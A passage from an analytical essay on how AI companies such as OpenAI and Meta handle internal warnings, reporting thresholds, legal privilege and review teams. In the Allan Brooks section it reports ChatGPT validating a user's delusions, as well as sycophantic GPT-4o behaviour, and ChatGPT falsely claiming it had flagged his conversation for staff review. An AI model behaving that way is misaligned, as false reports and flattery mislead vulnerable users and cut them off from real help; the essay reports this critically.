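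One reason for restraint is that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. If they expect a visit from the police, some will stop, and the chatbot can no longer direct them to help. Another is that a visit can go badly. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders who came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025 his father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

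Taylor's father knew him and had good reason to call the police, whereas OpenAI would be sending officers to someone it knew only through chat messages. But the case also supports alerting the police, because Taylor had told ChatGPT the same day that he planned to "spill blood" and provoke the police into shooting him, and officers who knew this might have approached him differently.

The strongest reason for a high threshold is arithmetic. Suppose that 800 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack. These numbers, apart from the 800 million, are invented. The software flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. Reviewers then keep 80% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. A strict test for imminence keeps half of the remaining real cases and 2% of the remaining false ones. At each stage, the share of cases that are real is

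real cases ÷ (real cases + false cases).

| Stage | Real cases | False cases | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 800 | about 800 million | 0.0001% |
| After the software | 720 | about 800,000 | 0.09% |
| After human review | 576 | about 8,000 | 6.7% |
| After the test for imminence | 288 | about 160 | 64% |

Without the last test, the police would visit about 14 harmless people for every planner. With it, they would visit roughly one harmless person for every two planners, but nobody would tell them about 288 planners the reviewers had already found. Dropping the test would add about 27 false alarms for each extra planner reported.

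Whether that is too many depends on what happens after a report. A quiet conversation with a local officer who knows the family is a small burden to impose for a chance to prevent a massacre, but an armed raid is a large one. A company could also do something short of calling the police, such as asking an outside specialist for an opinion within a day. The main difficulty is that reviewers don't know any of these percentages, because they seldom learn what happened to the people they didn't report.

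### How the threshold changed

Solomon and other Canadian ministers met OpenAI representatives on 24 February. Solomon was disappointed that the company had brought no "substantial new safety protocols", according to Geist. The Logic quotes the justice minister, Sean Fraser, telling reporters that there were "systemic issues" in how OpenAI assessed whether a threat was credible and imminent. O'Leary's letter arrived two days later with a list of commitments.

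In it, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its criteria "several months ago" with the help of mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Staff no longer needed to see a target, a means and a time in the conversation before finding a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are.

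It is unclear exactly when the changes took effect. Global News asked OpenAI and got no answer. If they came before the shooting, staff could have applied the new criteria to accounts they had recently banned. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review. It would have been a lot of work, but a company that decides its old rule was too strict has some reason to reopen the cases that came closest to meeting it, particularly those its staff had argued about.

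OpenAI's April 2026 description still words the threshold as "imminent and credible", but the evidence that can satisfy it has changed. This restores some of the judgement that a stricter checklist had taken away from reviewers, and will probably produce more false alarms. The company also announced a "trusted contact", a person whom an adult user can name in advance and whom OpenAI may notify if the user seems to need support. This gives staff an option between doing nothing and calling the police, though people planning violence may not sign up for it.

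Altman apologised to the town in April in a letter to its local newspaper, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the authorities. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Altman's apology and O'Leary's letter suggest that OpenAI now blames the old criteria rather than the people who applied them. But if the Journal's report is right, some of those people saw at the time that following the criteria might be a mistake, and under the process they could act on that only by persuading somebody senior.

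Eby had already asked for a national threshold for when every AI company must alert the police. Such a rule would settle who decides, and executives couldn't relax it to suit the company. It could also lead companies to report almost everything so that nobody could blame them later. Reviewers would still have to interpret words like "credible".

### Letters to the chief executive

Some warnings reach company leaders without going through front-line staff. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded them to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Kwon told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

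The emails were read sooner than most complaints are, even though the people who sent them were having a wonderful time. A support desk would have had no category for them, and any measure of user satisfaction would have counted them as a success. It took a human reader to find the messages disturbing. Altman's decision to pass them on is one of the better examples of someone noticing an ethical problem that the company's figures would have hidden.

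What the senior colleagues did next is much less clear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report whether anybody showed the March emails to the people who decided to launch the sycophantic GPT-4o update in late April. The emails described what too much validation could do to a person, so the launch discussion might have gone differently if a tester who thought the model felt off had been able to quote from them.

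### Allan Brooks and the support desk

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, who ran a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he spent more than 300 hours with the chatbot over the following weeks. It convinced him that he had invented a revolutionary form of mathematics and had to warn security agencies about what it could do. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. His belief began to weaken when he described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real close to zero.

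Brooks then tried to alert OpenAI through ChatGPT. The chatbot told him it had submitted several critical flags and that staff would review the conversation as a "high-severity incident", but it had no ability to do this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole exchange, told Nolan that he found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the feature was new. The company confirmed that it didn't exist. A false confirmation like this is worse than none because the user may stop trying to reach a real person.

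Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support desk. Adler's post about the case, which the blog entry *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reproduces in part, describes the replies. Brooks reported severe psychological harm, offered full transcripts, and said he feared that others might not get away in time. After some automated messages, OpenAI told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about their conversations. He replied that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the Trust & Safety or legal team. The next message said that chatbots can be wrong and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down.

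Each reply might have suited someone else's question, but it didn't address what Brooks had raised. He had written a detailed account of a harm that OpenAI badly needed to understand. In the most revealing reply, support directed him to the thumbs-down button, which would have reduced his account to one negative rating among millions. Ratings of this kind had helped to make the model flatter people.

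According to the complaint, a support agent eventually wrote that the company understood the gravity of the situation, and that it showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler saw no sign that support had passed the case to Trust & Safety, but he could see only the messages Brooks received, so he can't rule out that an agent raised it internally.

Adler also applied OpenAI's own classifiers to more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages in one of the conversations. They flagged 83% for excessive validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for telling the user how unique he was, though the rates varied between conversations. Adler ran the test afterwards, so it doesn't prove that any employee had seen such a flag in May, but it shows that OpenAI had tools that could have found the problem before Brooks reported it. Adler told Nolan that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the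 safety loop".

Brooks's lawyers argue that ChatGPT's later list of what he had suffered, such as skipped meals, indicates that OpenAI was aware of his experience. This is weak evidence of what staff knew, because nobody at the company learns what a chatbot has written unless they read it. The more likely failure is that OpenAI held all the information but nobody with the power to act had looked at it.

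OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress. The quoted statement is about the model and doesn't address Adler's additional recommendation to staff support teams properly.

### Complaints as evidence for a product team

Complaints are a bad way to count harm because they overrepresent people who recovered. Users who have died can't complain, and those who are still deluded have no reason to. Brooks, for example, could report his delusion only after he had stopped believing it.

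A random sample of conversations is better than complaints for counting how often a problem occurs. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a team under Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, analysed such a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. With 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that is about 560,000 people. But someone who read the conversations of 1,000 random users might well find no such cases. A team also has to know what to look for before it can measure it. A few letters like Brooks's can help with this, because each describes what went wrong as the user experienced it.

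Employees can also provide this kind of information. In June 2025 Heidecke gave an internal talk about making ChatGPT safer for vulnerable users. Afterwards, he said, colleagues approached him at lunch or on Slack, and some told him about difficult experiences in their own families. They might never have filed a ticket about these experiences, and they thought them worth telling only once they saw that someone was responsible for the problem.

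### An earlier debate that changed a policy

OpenAI's staff had discussed emotional dependence on chatbots long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, one of its customers was Replika, an app that used OpenAI's language model to create AI friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. Adler, who worked at OpenAI at the time, recalled to Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on public forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts.

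Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, went beyond the forum posts and tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some of its answers contained disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees then debated the issue in memos and on Slack. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content".

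Several things probably helped this escalation go better than the later ones. Staff were discussing a general policy and had no launch to delay. Krueger had test results to present as well as concerns. Refusing meant disappointing one customer, whereas making ChatGPT less flattering in 2025 risked disappointing hundreds of millions of users and missing a growth target. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't establish that the debate caused the new policy, and OpenAI may have had commercial or legal reasons to avoid erotic content anyway.

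The new policy also missed much of what had worried Krueger and her colleagues. They were concerned about vulnerable people depending on a chatbot, but the policy was about sexual content, so Brooks's conversations about mathematics wouldn't have broken it. The company regulated adult content because a rule about it is easy to write and enforce, while nobody has a good definition of unhealthy dependence. Late in 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic conversations for adults. Krueger told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

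A smaller signal led to a better response in 2024. Outside testers who tried ChatGPT's new voice mode began thanking it more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. In response, safety researchers at OpenAI designed a study with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The voice did not matter, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may be a result of loneliness as much as a cause of it. Still, the finding should worry anyone who treats time spent with a chatbot as a sign of success.

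### The people who read the messages

Hardly any front-line staff speak in these accounts. Nobody in them is identified as having read the Tumbler Ridge conversation or answered Brooks's emails. Kwon speaks on behalf of the investigators, who he says come to work knowing they may make a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives." This is their boss's description, given during a lawsuit, though it may well be true. Adler and Krueger describe what they saw as researchers, not as support agents or reviewers.

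The closest to an inside account comes from Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a non-profit that studies AI risks. He told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who profit from the product. This is an argument for regulation, and it doesn't show how reviewers spend their day, how many cases they read in an hour or what happens to those who keep escalating cases.

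Those details would explain both cases better than another executive's statement would. Even a thoughtful reviewer will rely on the criteria when they have four minutes for each account, and so will a support agent whose manager counts closed tickets. OpenAI reasonably holds its reviewers to confidentiality to protect users, but it could publish their caseloads and how often managers reject their recommendations without compromising any user's privacy.

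## Legal risk in court records, leaked documents and testimony

If one of the lawsuits against OpenAI goes far enough, lawyers could demand messages from the reviewers and support agents who are missing from its public accounts, and question them under oath. People who build AI products know this, and it can affect how they behave long before anyone sues. The risk of a lawsuit can help someone who is worried about a product get time and money to address the problem. It can also make that person afraid to put the worry in writing, and lead a team to ask whether it could defend a release in court when it should be asking whether the release is right.

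### Regulation as an argument for ethical work

Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed tell their managers that ethics work is a condition of selling in regulated markets. This argument has an advantage over most ethical arguments because nobody has to prove that obeying the law will raise revenue, whereas companies tend to want irrefutable numbers before they accept lower engagement. A law can help even before it takes effect. Practitioners cited the European Union's AI Act while it was still pending, and some worked with people who had helped to draft it.

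Regulation also seems to affect what staff notice. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI, and many attributed this to EU rules, especially the privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. In the United States and Britain, people more often learned about responsible AI from company policies and public debate. The law may not fully explain the difference, since German participants also credited their country's tradition of worker councils.

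But knowing a rule doesn't give a team the means to follow it. In some studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal their commitment, but they rarely supported it systematically or assigned people who knew how to do it. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that organizations adopt formal policies to appear legitimate, often without changing their daily work.

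The argument also needs a relevant law. In April 2025, a tester who disliked GPT-4o's flattery would have struggled to name a rule it broke. Lawsuits over deaths and delusions have since given testers something to cite, although a manager can still reply that the company would win in court.

### Discovery and privilege

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, including emails, chat messages and drafts, through a process called discovery. Lawyers can also take depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before the trial. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit is legally required to preserve relevant records, including those that could hurt its case.

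The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It exists so that clients will be frank and lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025) cites an old remark that half of a decent lawyer's practice is telling would-be clients that they are being foolish and should stop.

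Attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, so an employee can't give it up. It covers the conversation with the lawyer but not the facts they discussed. If a tester writes to a company lawyer that a chatbot encourages delusions, the company may be able to withhold the message, but the privilege doesn't protect the facts about the chatbot's behaviour.

A court must still decide whether a message marked "privileged" really is, says David Levine, a law professor quoted in the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). This is often hard because company lawyers give business advice too. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents, after opposing lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" (Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). Their evidence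 included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv". The joke on the hats proves little, but the order suggests that the judge wasn't willing to accept Meta's labels without further checks.

### When silence is cheaper

Lawyers have good reasons to care how staff write. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta in a dispute over privilege, cites a guide for company lawyers on avoiding "the Internal Document from Hell". An employee who writes "this is negligence" may only be guessing, but the other side in a lawsuit can present the guess as the company's conclusion. The guide recommends that people who go beyond what they know make clear they are giving an opinion.

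Even without legal risk, a worried tester would do well to describe the specific behaviour and the harm it might cause. "It agreed with me in 18 of 20 conversations, and I think that could hurt someone in distress" is easier to defend in court than "this thing is dangerous", and it tells the team more. Legal caution becomes a problem when staff learn not to write down their concerns at all.

The earlier illustration of who pays for ignoring a warning can show why they might. The team bore only a quarter of any harm, so shipping had an expected cost to it of 0.5, against 1 for waiting. Now suppose that a company pays far more in court if somebody had warned it in writing, and that this raises the team's share of the harm to 0.6. With a written warning, the same 0.1 chance of a harm of 20 costs the team

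0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.2.

The team would now rather wait, at a cost of 1. But if the tester only mentions the worry over lunch, the team can still ship at an expected cost of 0.5. So the team does best when nobody writes the warning down, but users are worse off.

If the team's share were 0.6 with or without a written warning, the team would gain nothing by staying silent and would wait in both cases. American negligence law lies somewhere in between. A company can be liable for what it should have known as well as what it did know, so ignorance is not a complete defence. But proof that the company knew makes a case easier for the plaintiff to win and can lead to punitive damages. Legal risk should therefore encourage candour most where courts treat deliberately failing to look for problems as harshly as knowing about them.

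### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what the company's AI assistant and chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The standards allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. They also let chatbots give users untrue medical claims and write racist arguments that white people are cleverer than Black people. According to the Reuters report as carried by Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

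Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. The company said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* that its policies prohibited content that sexualises children, and that the hundreds of examples and notes were separate from those policies. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Meta said the passage was an error.

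An error is plausible in a document with hundreds of examples, but the approvers either read the passage and accepted it or approved the document without reading it properly. If they didn't read it properly, each department may have assumed that another had checked the examples, which Bandura would call diffusion of responsibility. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the leak shows who approved the document but not what they said about it. Margin comments on earlier drafts would be better evidence than the list of approvers.

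The document said that the outputs it allowed weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". It set the limit of what Meta would tolerate, which is a different question from how a chatbot ought to treat a child. It drew some very fine distinctions, for instance by letting a chatbot demean people for a protected characteristic such as race but not dehumanise them. People who train and test chatbots need to know where the limits are, but a reviewer who spends an afternoon on such distinctions could easily stop asking why the company wants to be anywhere near the limit.

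Early in 2026, New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta produced evidence about an earlier stage of the decisions, in internal emails and messages the state had obtained through discovery. According to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a copy of a news report, the documents indicate that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use Meta's AI companions, and that safety staff warned the companions were capable of sexual interactions. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations.

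If the state is right, this wasn't ethical fading, because staff named the harm before the decision. They also wrote the messages without knowing there would be a scandal, so hindsight didn't shape them. But New Mexico's lawyers chose which messages to quote, and they were looking for the worst. A message that explains Zuckerberg's reasons, or shows him accepting other safeguards, would have been less useful to them. The phrase "driven by Zuckerberg" is the state's interpretation, not an employee's wording.

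### Research on children at Meta

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children who used its virtual reality products. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn accused Meta of manipulating research to hide dangers to users, and thanked five other current and former employees for joining the disclosure. Cayce Savage, who had specialised in young people's safety, said she was explicitly told not to study the kinds of harm children were experiencing. Sattizahn recalled an order to erase evidence that children in Germany had been solicited (WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*).

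Congress scrutinised Meta in 2021 because an employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked its research on teenagers. The six researchers alleged that Meta then began using lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive research, and that the legal team wanted "plausible deniability" (AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025)). If the allegation is true, Meta responded to the leak partly by limiting what it learned from its own research.

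The law may have encouraged this. The main American law on children's online privacy applies to a general-audience service once it actually knows it is collecting data from a child under 13. A study that finds many such children in a virtual reality game therefore creates legal obligations as well as bad publicity. According to Godoy, Savage told the senators that Meta had shut down research showing it knew children were using the products.

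Meta rejected the accusations. A spokeswoman told the Washington Post, which first reported them, that a few examples had been stitched together to fit a false narrative. She said Meta had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety and wellbeing.

Both sides could be right about the facts, because the number of studies doesn't show what researchers were allowed to ask. A letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn, citing the whistleblowers' exhibits, quotes guidance that researchers couldn't ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss "dieting or body image concerns". A company that rules out the subject won't learn whether its product causes the problem. A badly run survey could upset a vulnerable child, but the usual remedy would be parental consent and a trained interviewer.

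Fear of publicity can be sincere too. In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't release its user research, because a famous leak had shown how people could misinterpret it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). But this is an argument against publishing research, and the whistleblowers' main complaint was that Meta stopped its own staff from conducting it.

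MLex (2026) reports that since the hearing, Sattizahn has testified at New Mexico's trial against Meta, where the company's lawyers would have had a chance to test his claims by cross-examining him. Meta lost that case at a cost of $942 million, but the result doesn't confirm everything he said. In a similar case in Los Angeles, the judge limited what he could say, and he didn't testify.

### What courts made of the lawyers' advice

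The best evidence that lawyers influenced Meta's research comes from four internal documents, written between November 2022 and July 2023, about teenagers on its social media platforms. In the documents, researchers pass on what the company's lawyers told them. Meta gave the documents to the District of Columbia during a lawsuit and then tried to take them back, saying they were privileged.

Two of the documents concern advice to remove findings that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable because of their stage of development, since government investigators might use those findings. Another describes efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of litigation risk. The last concerns researchers' planned presentation to Meta's executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

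In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta couldn't withhold the documents. Privilege doesn't protect advice that a client uses to commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and she wrote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so. Meta replied that no research findings had been deleted or destroyed (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

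Two courts in California then considered the same four documents and disagreed with Williams. The federal court accepted sworn statements from the employees concerned, which Williams had declined to consider, and noted that the documents still existed in versions from before and after the legal advice. The Los Angeles court held that a company can get confidential legal advice on the direction of its research and on whether to publish it, as long as the company doesn't destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation.

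| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | D.C. Superior Court | Meta must hand over the four documents |
| 12 January 2026 | Federal court in northern California | The crime-fraud exception doesn't apply to the same documents |
| 15 January 2026 | Los Angeles County Superior Court | The exception doesn't apply |
| 18 May 2026 | Federal magistrate judge in California | Lawyers' messages urging changes to a slide deck are privileged, but Meta must produce the original deck |
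| 16 July 2026 | D.C. Court of Appeals | Refuses to overturn the October order |
| 21 August 2026 | Federal court in northern California | Lawyers' comments on ongoing research are generally business advice, which isn't privileged |

Meta had asked the appeal court for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order to a lower court that requires a "clear and indisputable" mistake. The court found no such mistake, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The appeal judges could have refused the writ without fully agreeing with Williams.

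The May ruling (*Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, Daily Journal, 2026) and the August ruling both distinguish legal advice from research. In August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave the example of a lawyer who tells a researcher to change report "A", which the company then issues as "A1". The lawyer's message might be privileged, but the researcher could still tell a jury what was in A. She said she would consider each message separately, and she upheld Meta's privilege claim over one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's opinion.

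This protects a jury quite well, but not the people inside the company who read only A1. The planned presentation to executives is therefore the most troubling of the four documents. It was intended for the people with the power to change the product, and they would have made their decisions without any findings that a lawyer removed. The D.C. order doesn't show what the executives eventually saw. The documents also give the lawyers' advice second-hand, although Meta didn't dispute their accuracy.

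A company could reduce this problem by letting its lawyers correct researchers' wording but not their findings, and by always giving the original version to whoever makes the decision. The lawyers could add their own advice in a separate privileged memo.

### The Meta settlement and the lawsuits over chatbots

Five days after the August ruling, Meta settled with the states whose trial Gonzalez Rogers was hearing. Reports differ slightly on the amount. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown: at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt similar protections for young people. The judge approved the deal the same day and raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

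Meta denied all wrongdoing, according to Scientific American. The settlement ended the trial in its second week, before the jury could decide whether the states' account of Meta's decisions was true. A company may settle a weak case against it to avoid the risk and expense of a trial, so even a payment this large doesn't establish wrongdoing. Earlier that summer, Gonzalez Rogers had rejected all five of Meta's attempts to restrict the states' evidence (MLex's *Meta loses bid to block evidence from trial against state AGs* (2026)), so Meta also had an incentive to settle before more of its internal messages became public.

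Meta's settlement with the states concerns Facebook and Instagram. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists terms including a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and an independent auditor, but none mentions chatbots. Thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

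Litigation over chatbots is much smaller. By early September 2026, Bond had counted more than 30 lawsuits in American courts over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, and 30 new complaints over the Tumbler Ridge shooting brought the total above 60. That total overstates the number of separate incidents, because so many complaints concern one shooting. Most of the cases filed before those 30 involved ChatGPT. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, without warning that it could be dangerous. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation.

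Discovery takes years, so most of what the public knows about decisions at AI companies still comes from leaks, interviews and one-sided complaints. The states sued Meta in 2023 and reached trial in 2026. On that timetable, a team that launches a chatbot today may have to explain its own messages to a jury in about 2029.

### The Raine complaint and a week of testing

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best-known chatbot case, leaves much unsettled. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked with ChatGPT for months, died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI brought forward the original launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google announcement by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. They also allege that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI denies responsibility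 for Adam's death.

The claim about the week has some independent support. In July 2024, long before the lawsuit, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI employees had felt pressured to rush the tests, and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to finish the tests but that the schedule had been tight. The allegation that Altman overruled people is harder to check without internal messages.

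Even if the whole allegation is true, it may not explain what happened to Adam Raine. The rushed tests the Post described were meant to detect catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons. Another month of those tests might have revealed nothing about how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager.

A more relevant part of the complaint says that GPT-4o handled every request for self-harm instructions correctly when OpenAI originally tested it with single questions, but that its success rate fell to 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. Tests of longer conversations take time to design, so a tight deadline could have contributed to the failure to run them originally. But a team with plenty of time could have made the same mistake if nobody thought about long conversations. The test plans and the messages about the launch date would help show which it was,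 if the case gets far enough for a court to see them.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

An employee who can't persuade the company may want to tell someone outside it. Two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend ways to do this when internal channels fail, but it is still unclear how journalists or non-profits could help. California's SB 53, the main American law written for AI developers, took effect in January 2026 and bars them from punishing certain employees for reporting certain dangers.

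SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To report a concern under the law, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a few listed kinds, such as a biological attack. Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

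Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They have to send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports on to directors and officers at least every quarter. This could make a difference, since a common complaint is that a warning goes up the hierarchy and nobody hears of it again.

Many people with something to report fall outside these rules. A tester who thinks a chatbot is too flattering is not describing a catastrophic risk, and may not have a job that the law covers. The law also doesn't protect contractors, who do much of the data labelling and content review, or people who go straight to a newspaper. It would not have helped Meta's researchers, because their concerns were about harassment and grooming in virtual reality.

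California also has an older law that protects employees in general, but only when they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation. Much of what worries people in product teams is lawful, so an employee can be right that a product is hurting users and still have no protection for saying so. This is a strong reason to have internal rules that go further than the law. Legislators could also widen the protection. The European Union's whistleblower directive, for example, covers contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees, although it too applies only to breaches of the law.

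Even employees covered by SB 53 may have to sue to enforce it. They must first show that their report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Employees who win can recover legal fees. The case will probably depend on dated messages that show what they reported and when, so a tester who had learned to raise concerns only in conversation would have very little evidence.

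## Changes to review teams, veto powers and outside assessment

Employees whom no law protects must rely on their company's own rules about who may object to a release and who may stop one. Companies change these rules fairly often, and comparing reviews before and after a change gives rough evidence of what helps careful judgement if outsiders can find out who could block a release, whom those people reported to and how long they had to review it. Outsiders usually learn only part of this, and the company has often changed its products and budgets at the same time.

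### Ethics suppression and ethics washing

Frimpong's comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft traces *ethics suppression*, in which oversight exists on paper but has little practical effect, to shifts in authority, time or priorities. *Ethics washing* is the older charge that a company adopts principles or committees mainly to look responsible, without changing much of what it does. Both involve decoupling, a gap between formal policy and actual practice, but suppression can happen even when leaders set up a review team sincerely, if they stop giving it time as competition grows.

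A suppressed review team may recover if it gets its time and authority back, but if a company only wants the appearance of ethical review, adding reviewers will only improve its image. An observer can't distinguish the two cases without knowing what the leaders intended. Frimpong relied on public documents such as company policies, executives' statements and press reports, and acknowledges that these don't reveal confidential discussions and that a single researcher interpreted them all.

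At Google, Frimpong found that engineering, policy, legal, product and research staff all shared responsibility for ethics, which made the work visible but disputes hard to settle. At Meta, oversight tended to come after products were already in use. At OpenAI, pressure to deploy quickly left less room for caution, delay or dissent.

Frimpong chose these companies because they faced strong competition and had already had public disputes over ethics or governance. Because all of them had both, comparing them can't show that competition weakens oversight. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, but still took the company as evidence that well-established oversight is at risk. If conflict and the lack of it both support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. The study is more useful as a list of things to look for, such as reviewers who can only advise and schedules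 that leave no time for discussion.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team during a round of layoffs. The team had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. It showed product teams how to apply the company's rules, which a separate Office of Responsible AI wrote.

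Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting. In it, John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider the cut. He said he probably wouldn't, because the pressure hadn't changed.

The recording is unusually direct evidence that competition shaped a review team, because a manager gave competition as the reason before there was any scandal to explain. The case looks more like suppression than ethics washing, since the team had done real work for years. The team had influence but, as far as Platformer's report shows, no veto, so Microsoft could remove it without changing anyone's formal power to stop a release.

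Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people across its product teams who are responsible for its AI principles. This is reasonable because someone inside a product team hears about decisions sooner than a central adviser, but that person usually reports to the manager who has promised the launch date.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

In May 2025, NPR reporters Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond described internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks. Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases immediately gets a decision and a list of requirements from an AI system. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements.

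Meta said it wanted to speed up decisions, was automating only low-risk ones, and would still have people review new and complex issues. Automation could improve the serious reviews by giving assessors more time for them. For example, if assessors handled 1,000 changes a year and software took over the 900 easiest, they would have an average of ten times as long per change, provided that Meta kept all the assessors.

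But the documents also showed that Meta was considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. The sorting depends on what the product team writes in the questionnaire. A team that makes a chatbot warmer could truthfully answer that the change collects no new data and adds no new feature, and get approval in seconds. A human assessor might have asked what "warmer" meant. For most changes, the process moves the power to hold a release from an assessor to a team that wants to ship, and leaves almost no time to reconsider.

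### OpenAI before the summer of 2026

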